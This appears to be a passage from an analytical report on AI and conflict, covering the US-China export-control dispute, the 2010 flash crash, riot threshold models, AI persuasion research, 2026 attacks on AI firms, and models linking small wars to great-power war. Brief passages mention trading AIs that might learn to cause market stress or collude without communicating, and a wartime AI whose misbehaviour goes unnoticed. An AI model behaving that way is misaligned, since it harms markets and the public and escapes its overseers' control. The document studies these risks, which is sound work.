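China threatened countermeasures but did not impose any on rare earths. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes another economist, Alicia Garcia Herrero. She thought divisions in the American government gave Beijing a reason to protect its relationship with Trump, and that renewed rare-earth controls would destroy the truce. Eight days after the chip rule, China extended its suspension of the older ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

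The robot controls show how uncertain these judgements are. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* describes them as retaliation for American restrictions on foreign robots in July. The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* says they could give China leverage, and they came two weeks before another summit. China cited national security, and some of the machines do have military uses. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, sees a longer-term policy of controlling every technology in which Chinese firms play a key role. If he is right, the controls might have come even without American provocation.

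Companies carry out much of this coercion. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* explains that the November rule requires American suppliers to get permission before selling chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. The limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Exporters and data centres must also investigate who owns their customers, so the rule could help Washington monitor the trade as well as restrict it.

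Unlike a sailor ordered to hold fire, a chip seller that obeys an export ban loses customers and money. After the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, data centres in Southeast Asia rented more and more computing power to Chinese firms. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank cited in Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. The November rule extended controls to this trade in third countries, so the dispute spread partly because firms had found a way around the earlier restrictions.

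### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A market can collapse without any government trying to harm another. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, investigated and published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

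Bad economic news from Europe had already made investors nervous. By mid-afternoon, sellers were having trouble finding buyers, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) recalls in his statement *Crash Cart*. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures on the S&P 500 index of American shares. A person could have managed the sale, but the firm left it to an algorithm. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes.

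High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. By 2:41 they were selling too, and over the next three minutes the futures fell by about 3%. Other traders profit from gaps between the prices of futures and shares. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes how these traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

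With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, which the official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), called a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded about 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading could make the selling algorithm sell faster, because its target depended on volume. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, its target for the next would be 1,800. If they exchanged 60,000, the target would be 5,400, even if nobody new wanted to buy. By 2:45:27 the futures had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

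At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover. But many firms had paused their own systems to work out what was happening, which left some individual shares with almost no buyers, and a few sold for a cent. By about 3:00 most prices were close to normal again.

Andrei Kirilenko and his colleagues later studied records of individual trades in *The Flash Crash* (2017). They found that high-frequency traders in the E-Mini kept trading in much the same way when prices fell as they had on the three previous days. The same programs could therefore be harmless on Monday and part of a collapse on Thursday, depending on what other traders were doing, so testing each program separately might not have revealed the danger.

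Euromoney's *Securities trading* soon reported doubts in the industry about the official explanation. In 2015 American authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. Researchers disagree about how much he contributed to the fall. Even if he contributed a lot, nobody could have stopped it at 2:45 by threatening or reassuring him.

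### Many traders, one model

The trading programs of 2010 mostly followed fixed rules. Newer systems can learn from data and may react to a shock in ways that their owners didn't choose. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, warned in 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms buy and sell together. The Bank of England raised the same concern in April 2025, and added that a system might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it.

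To see why similarity matters, suppose that ten funds each have a 10% chance of selling heavily on any given day, and that the market can absorb four sellers but not five. If the funds decide independently, five or more will sell on the same day about once in 600 days. If they all use one model, either all ten sell or none do, and the market collapses one day in ten. Each fund sells on 10% of days in both cases, so a regulator who checked each fund separately would see no difference.

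It is unclear how similar the models are. The Financial Stability Board reported in October 2025 that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring the use of AI in finance. Evidence from experiments is mixed. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve gave language models a trading task in which people often copy others and ignore their own information. The models copied less than people did, though they could be led to copy others when explicitly guided to maximise profit. That is reassuring about imitation, but copies of one model can make the same mistake without imitating each other. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found in simulations that trading programs that learn by trial and error can collude without communicating, which would also harm a market.

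So AI could make cascades either rarer or more common. Speed may not be the main problem, since trading was already too fast for people to follow in 2010. A large language model is slower than a high-frequency trading program, and might matter more by influencing what thousands of investors decide to sell over a day or a week.

### Two theories for one kind of harm

The case for separate models is strong even among economic harms. To end a trade war, a government has to find out what its opponent wants and offer some of it. That approach could not have stopped the flash crash, because the sellers had no demands.

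An exchange can also halt trading under its rules, because its members have accepted its authority. Nobody has that authority over the United States and China. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) reports China's complaint that the latest American tariff investigation violates World Trade Organization rules, but the organisation's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019. A national court can restrain its own government, though perhaps not for long. ETV Bharat's *China And Other US Trading Partners Hit Back* (2026) reports that the US Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's tariffs in February 2026, and that his administration announced in November that it planned to reinstate tariffs on most of the affected economies through a different legal procedure.

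Defenders of the general theories can reply that neither process needs its own theory. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponised interdependence partly in terms of gaining a bargaining advantage, and the Busan deal looks like the kind of settlement that bargaining theory predicts when both sides are losing from a dispute. Extensions of two months at a time also fit the theory, because they limit what each government can lose if neither trusts the other to keep a long promise. A cascade is plainly a case of feedback.

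This reply is reasonable about each process, but it needs a different theory for each. Bargaining theory doesn't cover market collapses, and feedback theory doesn't explain November 2026 well, when China protested a new restriction and then extended a concession. In Richardson's terms China reacted weakly that month, but it did so because a deadline was approaching and because of what Beijing hoped to get from Trump, which are matters for bargaining theory. Bargaining theory is also flawed because it treats the United States as one decision-maker, when the chip rule came out of a quarrel among several.

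The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* makes the most direct argument for a link between markets and war. It argues, by analogy with the 2010 flash crash, that military AI systems could escalate a battle by reacting to each other. The article concedes that a trading halt depends on central control, which a battlefield lacks. It proposes treaties that would build a similar pause into every military AI system, triggered by measures such as the number of combatants or fronts. An attacker might stay just below the trigger, or use the pause to keep what it had taken. Even if the mechanism is the same, the remedy would be harder to apply in war, because enemies would have to agree on a treaty, while an exchange could impose a five-second halt on its own.

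### What halts, stockpiles and truces can do

After the flash crash, the SEC worked with exchanges to introduce trading pauses for individual shares. The five-second stop in Chicago is the best-known evidence that pauses work, but it is a single case, and the buyers might have returned anyway. Later results were less encouraging. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges triggered more than 1,200 pauses in one day, which made it harder to value funds that held the affected shares. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016, triggered it on two of the first four trading days and then abandoned it. Many economists suspect that investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. In March 2020, American exchanges halted all trading four times as the pandemic spread, but prices kept falling until late that month. A halt can help when buyers are briefly missing, but it does little to stop investors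 who have good reasons to sell, and they may sell sooner if they can see that the threshold is near.

Against a chokepoint, the usual remedies are stockpiles and alternative suppliers, and they work better together:

months of supply = months of normal use in the stockpile ÷ (1 − share of needs met by other suppliers)

A six-month stockpile lasts less than seven months if other suppliers can meet a tenth of a country's needs, a year if they can meet half, and two years if they can meet three-quarters. Japan's experience suggests that a country can reduce its dependence on one supplier, but slowly. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan built up stocks, used less and invested in an Australian producer. Its dependence on China fell from roughly 90% to roughly 60% over about a decade. Semafor likewise expected the supplies covered by Trump's deals with Australia and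 Asian countries to take years to arrive.

Those years may be the dangerous ones, because a government that expects its chokepoint to weaken has a reason to use it while it still works, much as a declining power has a reason to start a preventive war. According to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*, the United States already accuses China of trying to stop companies from finding other suppliers. China insists that its laws are defensive. American chip controls create the same problem in reverse, because they encourage China to make its own chips.

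Truces work faster. The Busan agreement stopped a 100% tariff and the widest rare-earth controls within weeks, and the two governments have since extended it. They have been slower to carry out its terms. A Reuters analysis in Digi24's *Dincolo de strălucirea summitului* found that China was on course to meet its soybean pledge for 2026 but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, and that rare-earth shipments remained far below their level before the 2025 trade war. As of late November, the planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods had not taken effect.

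The truce has also left both governments free to start new disputes. China says the American communications regulator has taken more than 20 measures against it since the Busan meeting, and the disputes over rented computing power and humanoid robots both began during the truce. The truce has so far limited the intensity of the conflict over tariffs and minerals, but the conflict as a whole has spread to other goods and countries.

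## Separate models: how AI can lead to unrest and civil violence

Trump and Xi could suspend parts of their trade war because officials and companies follow each government's orders, but no one can make a similar agreement on behalf of a crowd. A riot depends on the separate choices of many people, most of them only loosely connected, and on how the police and the government respond once some of them have acted. This is the main reason to give civil-order harm its own causal model.

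### Grievance, opportunity and coordination

Social scientists usually explain unrest by grievance, opportunity and coordination. A grievance is a reason to act, such as a lost job or a killing by the police. Opportunity is how easy and safe it is to act, which depends on the number of police nearby and the chance of arrest. Coordination is how people learn where to go and whether others will join them. Grievances are far more common than riots, so a model based on grievance alone would predict too many riots.

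AI could affect people's grievances, their opportunity to act on them, and their ability to coordinate, in ways that make unrest more or less likely. Software that replaces workers could create a grievance, while facial recognition could reduce the opportunity to act on it. A fabricated video of a police beating could give people both a grievance and a place to gather.

A natural experiment suggests that coordination matters in its own right. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studied the Russian protests of 2011 and found that a 10% increase in a city's users of the social network VK raised the probability of a protest there by 4.6%. VK seems to have had this effect mainly by making protests easier to organise, since its spread did not turn people against the government.

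### One person in a hundred

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that the size of a riot can depend heavily on who happens to be in the crowd. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. Joining gets safer as a riot grows because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. Thresholds differ because some people need more safety than others.

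Suppose that 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins once one person is rioting, the person with threshold 2 joins once two are, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the person with threshold 0 would still break a window, but nobody would be willing to be the second rioter, and the riot would end with one participant.

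More generally, let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the altered crowd this happens at 1%. A reporter might describe the first crowd as a radical mob and the second as decent citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Similar grievances can therefore produce very different outcomes, and the size of a riot is a poor guide to how angry people were.

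The evenly spaced thresholds make this example unusually fragile, but Granovetter found a similar jump when thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation just below 12.2, about six people rioted, and just above it nearly everyone did. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) later found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to who is in the crowd. Real crowds may be more predictable than Granovetter's, since somebody might join on impulse and bring the number of rioters up to the next person's threshold.

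A city's risk of a large riot also depends on how many gatherings it has. If each gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a city with ten gatherings has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one. Granovetter offered this as a possible reason why American cities with larger black populations had more riots in the 1960s. Fabricated videos could raise the risk in the same way, by bringing people onto the streets more often.

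Granovetter also meant his model to cover strikes, voting and people leaving a dull lecture, and the process it describes resembles a market collapse. A defender of a general theory could fairly cite this range. But the model takes people's thresholds as given and leaves out the police. It doesn't explain why people have turned against a government or how they will react to an arrest, which are the things officials can most easily influence in a riot.

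### Threshing machines and lost winter work

Some of the best evidence that labour-saving technology can cause unrest comes from England in the early 1830s. The Captain Swing riots included more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, but a horse-powered threshing machine allowed one worker to do the work of five.

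In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared 9,674 parishes, using newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate the machines. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes where the machines had spread. That difference could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, and some other feature of a parish might have encouraged both machines and riots.

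Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil as a natural experiment. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay thus had fewer machines, for reasons unrelated to their labourers' mood. These parishes had been about as peaceful as others before 1830, but they saw less unrest during the Swing riots.

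On this estimate, each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots between 1830 and 1832, compared with about 0.4 in an ordinary regression. The larger figure probably overstates the effect of a single machine, because the records omit most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements had mentioned the machines in only 36 of those. If the records included one machine in nine everywhere, each real machine would have led to about 0.7 more riots, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

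The link was weaker where labourers had alternatives. It was about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest a manufacturing town, and also weaker where landowners had enclosed less of the common land on which labourers kept animals. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the soil method loses statistical power in the smaller samples. Machines were not the only cause of the unrest. The harvest was poor, news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium, and parishes closer to the first riot saw more unrest.

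Most research on income and unrest concerns losses, such as a fall in commodity prices. Threshing machines, by contrast, raised productivity and landowners' profits while depriving labourers of work. AI could do the same, and any promise to share the profits would face the commitment problem that Acemoglu and Robinson described. But Caprettini and Voth point out that threshing was the main source of winter income for the largest group of workers in most counties, and that the machines created no new skilled jobs. More recent technologies have mostly displaced smaller groups, and more slowly.

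### Young workers in exposed jobs

Much of the evidence that AI has already reduced employment is about young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from a large payroll company and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022.

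Economists disagree about the cause. Some point to the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and to cutbacks at technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reply that the gap remains when they compare workers within the same firm and when they leave out technology companies. But *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours.

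Research from early 2026 supports a cautious reading. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (2026), attributed the drop mainly to young people failing to find jobs, with layoffs playing little part. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers and only tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young ones. Both work for Anthropic, an AI company with an interest in the answer, but their findings are similar to the Dallas Fed's.

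If firms are mostly hiring less, unrest over jobs may be harder to start than it was in England in 1830. The threshers in a village knew each other and lost the same work in the same winter. Graduates who aren't hired are scattered across a country, may not know whether AI is to blame, and can often find some other job, so even if they are angry, they have less to coordinate around. A sudden wave of layoffs in one city would be more like the English case.

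### What false claims did in 2024

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. He was born in Cardiff, but within hours social media accounts had given him a false, Muslim-sounding name and claimed that he was an asylum seeker who had come by boat. The next evening a crowd attacked a mosque in Southport and the police protecting it. Riots broke out in other towns over the following week, and some rioters tried to set fire to hotels that housed asylum seekers.

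A committee of the British Parliament reported in *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) that false or unfounded claims about the killer received 155 million impressions on the platform X. These claims probably influenced which targets the rioters chose, since the mosque had no connection with the killings. It is harder to show that they caused the riots. The police had already said that the name was wrong, and a judge let the media publish the real one on 1 August, but some of the worst violence came the following weekend. The police inspectorate found no convincing evidence that any group had planned the disorder, and also pointed to deprivation and declining trust in the police.

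AI was used in these events, but its role was apparently minor. One widely viewed AI-generated image showed men in Muslim dress, one of them with a knife, behind a crying child. But the most important false claim was a name and a short story, which anyone could have written without AI.

Other research does connect online content to violence. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) found that when hostility to refugees was high in Germany, attacks on refugees rose most in towns with many Facebook users. The difference shrank during internet or Facebook outages. This is good evidence that social media can spread violence, but all of that content predates the present generation of AI.

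### Persuasion and invented crowds

Experiments have since shown that language models can change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

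*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments run before elections. In the United States, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were roughly ten points.

These effects are large for one conversation, but they are changes in survey answers. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas someone scrolling on a phone can ignore one. Rioting also carries risks that changing an opinion does not. The experiments make it plausible that AI could strengthen a grievance, but they don't show whether anyone would riot as a result.

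Deceiving people about each other may be more dangerous. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* that groups of AI agents could pose as thousands of independent people and create a false impression of agreement. In Granovetter's altered crowd, the riot ended with one person because nobody had a threshold of 1. If fake accounts convinced everyone that one more person had joined than really had, the two people with a threshold of 2 would join after the first window broke, and eventually all 100 would riot, even if the fake accounts made nobody angrier. The riot example is an inference from a simple model, and the warning about swarms is a forecast.

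### Attacks and protests over AI in 2026

In 2026 some people used violence against AI companies and their supporters. On 6 April someone fired about 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a new data centre, and left a note that read "no data centers". Four days later someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) alleges that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman.

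Fear of AI may explain the accused man's choice of target better than it explains the violence. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the criminal complaint refers to his writings about AI and "our impending extinction". But ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder.

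Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO’s Home* (2026) counts a gunshot fired from a car near Altman's house two days later as a second attack. Police booked two people for negligent discharge of a firearm, but the article doesn't connect them to opposition to AI.

The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads* found no demonstrable ties between the April attacks. In Granovetter's terms, the attackers resemble people with a threshold of 0, who act even if nobody else has, but nobody followed them. Still, many commentators on TikTok and similar platforms played down or justified the violence, which could make the next attacker feel less alone. In at least one case, the organised movement discouraged violence. A founder of Stop AI said that Moreno-Gama had asked on the group's chat server whether he could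 discuss violence, and that moderators told him it would get him banned.

Larger groups have mostly protested against data centres. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials in the United States and arrests of residents at public meetings. *Protesters break into Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam* (Head Topics) reports that more than 1,000 people demonstrated in Milan on 10 October and that campaigners planned events in 15 countries for early November.

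On 6 November protesters broke into the construction site in Amsterdam. Some clashed with police, who detained between 150 and 200 people on suspicion of trespassing. NDTV's *Protesters Climb Crane, Set Off Flares At Microsoft Data Centre Site* (2026) quotes one protester objecting to low-quality AI content, surveillance and the use of AI in war. Other campaigners were more concerned about electricity and water.

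In all these cases except the unexplained gunshot, AI was the target and objections to it were at least part of the stated or alleged motive. None of the reports describes the attackers or protesters using AI as a tool, or gives a lost job as the motive. The disputes over data centres look like familiar local conflicts over land and resources, which a council can resolve more easily than an outsider's fear that AI will cause human extinction.

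### Surveillance can keep streets quiet

Governments can also use AI to prevent unrest. If cameras made everyone in Granovetter's first crowd slightly more afraid of arrest, raising each threshold by one, nobody would break the first window and no riot would start, even though people's grievances had not changed.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local authorities in China bought more facial-recognition technology after episodes of unrest. Good weather normally makes protests more likely, but it had a smaller effect in places that had bought more of the technology. This suggests that facial recognition suppresses protest, at least where the police face few legal limits.

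Civil-order harm includes repression, so fewer protests don't necessarily mean less harm. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2021) found that Chinese counties with digital surveillance arrested more political activists and spent less on public goods. A government that can identify its opponents has less need to buy the support of everyone else. So surveillance may reduce the opportunity for unrest while adding to the grievances that cause it.

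It can also hide those grievances from the government. The economist Timur Kuran argued that the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone because people in eastern Europe had concealed their opposition to communist rule. When some protested openly, others discovered how many agreed with them. AI surveillance might prevent such a surprise by detecting opposition that people express only in private, or officials might mistake frightened silence for support. Research on local protests over a few years can't show which is more likely.

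The same technical improvement can therefore reduce one harm and increase another. Better identification of radar echoes makes a mistaken attack at sea less likely. Better identification of people in a crowd may prevent a riot, but it also helps a government imprison peaceful opponents.

### Income support, corrections and policing

Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs, because without them unrest becomes much more likely. This is a reasonable inference from the English riots, but his study of them with Caprettini didn't test it. England already had poor relief in 1830, and Voth and Caprettini lacked the data to control for discontent with it.

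*Austerity and Anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) provides more direct evidence. It finds that unrest in 25 European countries between 1919 and 2008 tended to rise when governments cut spending. Governments often make cuts during hard times, so the effect of the cuts is difficult to isolate, but the pattern held when the paper controlled for economic growth. Even if cuts do cause unrest, income support would do little for someone who is angry about a false story or a nearby data centre.

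Quick corrections prevent more rioting for the same effort, and Granovetter's example suggests why. If a correction raises one person's threshold from 1 to 2, only one person riots. If it instead raises another person's threshold from 50 to 51, 50 people riot.

Corrections do change beliefs. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) tested them in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, and most of the improvements in accuracy were still detectable more than two weeks later. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a conversation with a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. But people in an angry crowd may have neither the time nor the willingness for such a conversation.

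The Southport rioting spread after the truth was available, so corrections alone can't be relied on to stop unrest. People who already resented immigration could accept that the suspect's reported name was false and still be angry. British police chiefs have since advised forces to consider releasing the nationality and ethnicity of suspects in high-profile cases. That might stop some rumours, but it could provoke the unrest it is meant to prevent when the suspect is a foreigner.

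Police also affect whether a riot spreads once it has started. Suppose officers charge Granovetter's altered crowd, where one person is rioting, and injure several bystanders. If this angers everyone enough to lower their threshold by one, the two people with a threshold of 2 will now join the first rioter, and the rest will follow. Arresting only the first rioter might have stopped the riot.

Some evidence for this comes from football. In *Tackling football hooliganism*, Stott, Adang and colleagues (2008) studied England fans at the 2004 European Championship in Portugal. One police force kept riot squads out of sight, sent officers to talk to fans and stepped in early against individuals. There was very little disorder in its areas, but riots broke out in a resort policed by a different force that had not adopted this approach. Fans chose where to go, so this was not a controlled experiment.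 Most had also come to watch football, whereas police facing a crowd that is already trying to burn down an occupied hotel have little choice but to use force.

Police restraint during a riot is compatible with firm prosecution afterwards. Bell, Jaitman and Machin (2014), in *Crime Deterrence*, found that after courts imposed unusually harsh sentences for the 2011 London riots, the types of crime that rioters had committed fell across the city, including in areas that had seen no rioting. The study covers only the following six months, and much of the crime it measures is ordinary, so it is weaker evidence about whether harsh sentences would prevent another riot.

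## Linked models: shared causes and harms that spread

The linked-models position holds that separate models share some causes and that one kind of harm can set off another. Courts in London can deter looters, for example, but a rebellion that draws in a neighbour's army is no longer a problem for one country's police. Either claim could be true without the other. Drought causes both crop failures and forest fires, even where no fire reaches a field.

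### Smaller wars and larger risks

The most detailed attempt to build linked models for AI is an August 2026 paper by Kempkey and colleagues. Most research on AI and war concerns great powers such as the United States and China. Kempkey and colleagues instead study civil wars, wars between smaller countries, wars between a great power and a weaker opponent, and proxy wars, in which outside powers arm or fund the opposing sides. They start from the common assumption that these conflicts matter much less than great-power war as a source of catastrophe, and look for evidence against it.

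Its three hypotheses are that more of these smaller conflicts would raise the risk from great-power war, catastrophic terrorism and loss of control over AI. Each hypothesis has its own model. The terrorism model multiplies the number of attempted attacks by the share that succeed and the harm each success does. Wars mainly raise the success rate, because people who have flown drones in combat learn ways to evade defences that manuals don't teach. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones, but the attacks had risen before those reports. So far, human skill has spread rather than AI.

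The loss-of-control model has no equation because there is too little evidence. A government that is losing a war might deploy an AI system before testing it properly, let it replace missing officials, and struggle to notice when it misbehaves. The government might also become more cautious, since an unreliable weapon is most dangerous during a war. Kempkey and colleagues consider the starting assumption poorly supported for great-power war and terrorism, and leave control for further research.

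The hypothesis about great-power war matters most for comparing the three harms. It describes how civil-order harm could lead to military harm, since many of the smaller conflicts are rebellions. None of the paper's models covers economic harm.

### Model A: one war at a time

Two models connect smaller wars to great-power war. Model A follows the steps by which a particular conflict could grow:

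great-power wars per year = smaller wars per year × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that escalate towards a direct confrontation × (1 − share of those escalations that the great powers stop)

Suppose there are 60 smaller wars a year, which is close to the 61 conflicts involving at least one government that researchers recorded in 2024, the most since their data begin in 1946. The other numbers here are invented. If a tenth of the wars draw in opposing great powers, a twentieth of those escalate, and the great powers stop 95% of the escalations, the result is

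60 × 0.1 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.015

or about one great-power war every 67 years. If they stop only 90%, the result doubles to 0.03, or one every 33 years, because the share they fail to stop has risen from 5% to 10%. With the original success rate, it would take 120 smaller wars a year to do the same damage. When de-escalation almost always works, a slight weakening of it can matter more than a large increase in the number of wars.

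But the steps may not be independent. A government often uses a proxy so that it can deny involvement and avoid a direct clash. Kempkey and colleagues give the example of Russia, which fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 and faced a much more dangerous confrontation with NATO after it invaded openly in 2022. If cheap AI-enabled drones doubled great-power involvement to 0.2 but made that involvement so easy to deny that escalation fell to 0.02, the result would drop from 0.015 to 0.012.

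AI could make each step more or less likely. An autonomous weapon in a proxy war might hit a great power's ship by mistake, and fabricated recordings might make a rival's reassurances harder to believe, but better early warning could help governments stop a crisis. On balance, the paper judges it somewhat likely that proxy wars will raise the risk of great-power war, though the increase may be small. It expresses probability on a British government scale and applies that scale only to the direction of a change, so a rate that is "highly likely" to rise could rise by almost nothing.

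### Model B: a more dangerous background

A small war can also raise tension between great powers without drawing them into the fighting. Model B represents this with a multiplier, the instability effect:

great-power wars per year = instability effect × great-power crises per year × share of crises that become wars

A multiplier of 1 means that smaller wars make no difference. In an invented example with one crisis every two years and a 2% chance that each becomes a war, the background rate is 0.01 wars a year. If smaller wars raise the multiplier to 1.2, the rate becomes 0.012. Only the extra 0.002 comes from the smaller wars, so an estimate of their total effect should add 0.002 to the result of Model A, not the full 0.012. Even that may count some danger twice, since a proxy war that leads to a direct confrontation is also a great-power crisis.

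Shifting alliances are one source of instability. After Azerbaijan's military operation in 2023, Armenia turned from Russia towards Western security partners, and nobody yet knows how firmly these new partners will keep their promises. Military technology is another source. In Ukraine, software that scans drone footage flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange lessons from the war. Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They leave open whether this makes great-power war more likely, partly because cheap drones have arguably helped the defender in Ukraine, and attacking is less attractive when defenders have the advantage.

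The two models imply different remedies. Diplomats can reduce the risk in Model A by managing particular disputes, such as the one between China and the Philippines in the South China Sea. Reducing the risk in Model B may take arms control or steadier alliances.

### Five shared variables

The paper identifies five variables that appear in both models. The last column of this table goes beyond the paper by extending them to economic and civil-order harm.

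| Variable | In Model A | In Model B | Possible role in other harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | Bad information makes a crisis harder to stop | False stories erode trust between great powers | A false report can start a sell-off or gather a crowd |
| Time for decisions | Less time makes escalation more likely | A crisis moves faster than diplomacy | Short in a market collapse or riot, ample for export bans |
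| Threat perception | Fear leads great powers to join smaller wars | Fear raises tension generally | Encourages export bans, but has little to do with anonymous selling |
| Spread of capabilities | Better-armed rebels attract outside powers | Rivals gain weapons tested in combat | Arms rebels, but also gives police better surveillance |
| Erosion of norms | Governments feel freer to intervene or use force | Crises start more easily | May weaken trade rules and make political violence more acceptable |

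Both models concern great-power war, so the table's middle columns are evidence that the same variables recur in two accounts of one harm. The spread of capabilities also appears in the terrorism model. This overlap is useful for preventing war and terrorism, but it does not show that war, economic conflict and unrest share causes.

Information is the factor most likely to matter in military, economic and civil-order harms, because a false report can do damage on a warship, in a market or in the street. But its importance varies, because export bans involve no false report and the Southport riots continued after the false claims were corrected.

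The examples above also show why we can't set priorities by recurrence alone. Suppose a programme to improve information raised successful de-escalation in Model A from 95% to 96% and cut the instability effect in Model B from 1.2 to 1.1. Together these changes would prevent 0.004 great-power wars a year. A crisis line that raised de-escalation in Model A to 97% but left Model B unchanged would prevent 0.006 a year, so it would be the better purchase if the two cost the same.

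### The proxy wars that stayed small

The Cold War is the main historical test of Model A. The superpowers backed opposing sides in dozens of conflicts, and none became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union, which seems to count against the model. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the risk was high throughout and that the superpowers managed it, sometimes barely. They credit four things: the two governments had built channels for talking to each other, they usually had hours to decide, proxies acted independently enough to give their patrons some distance from the fighting, and each side knew which acts might provoke a nuclear response. They doubt that all of these will work as well when AI shortens the time for decisions and fills crises with false information.

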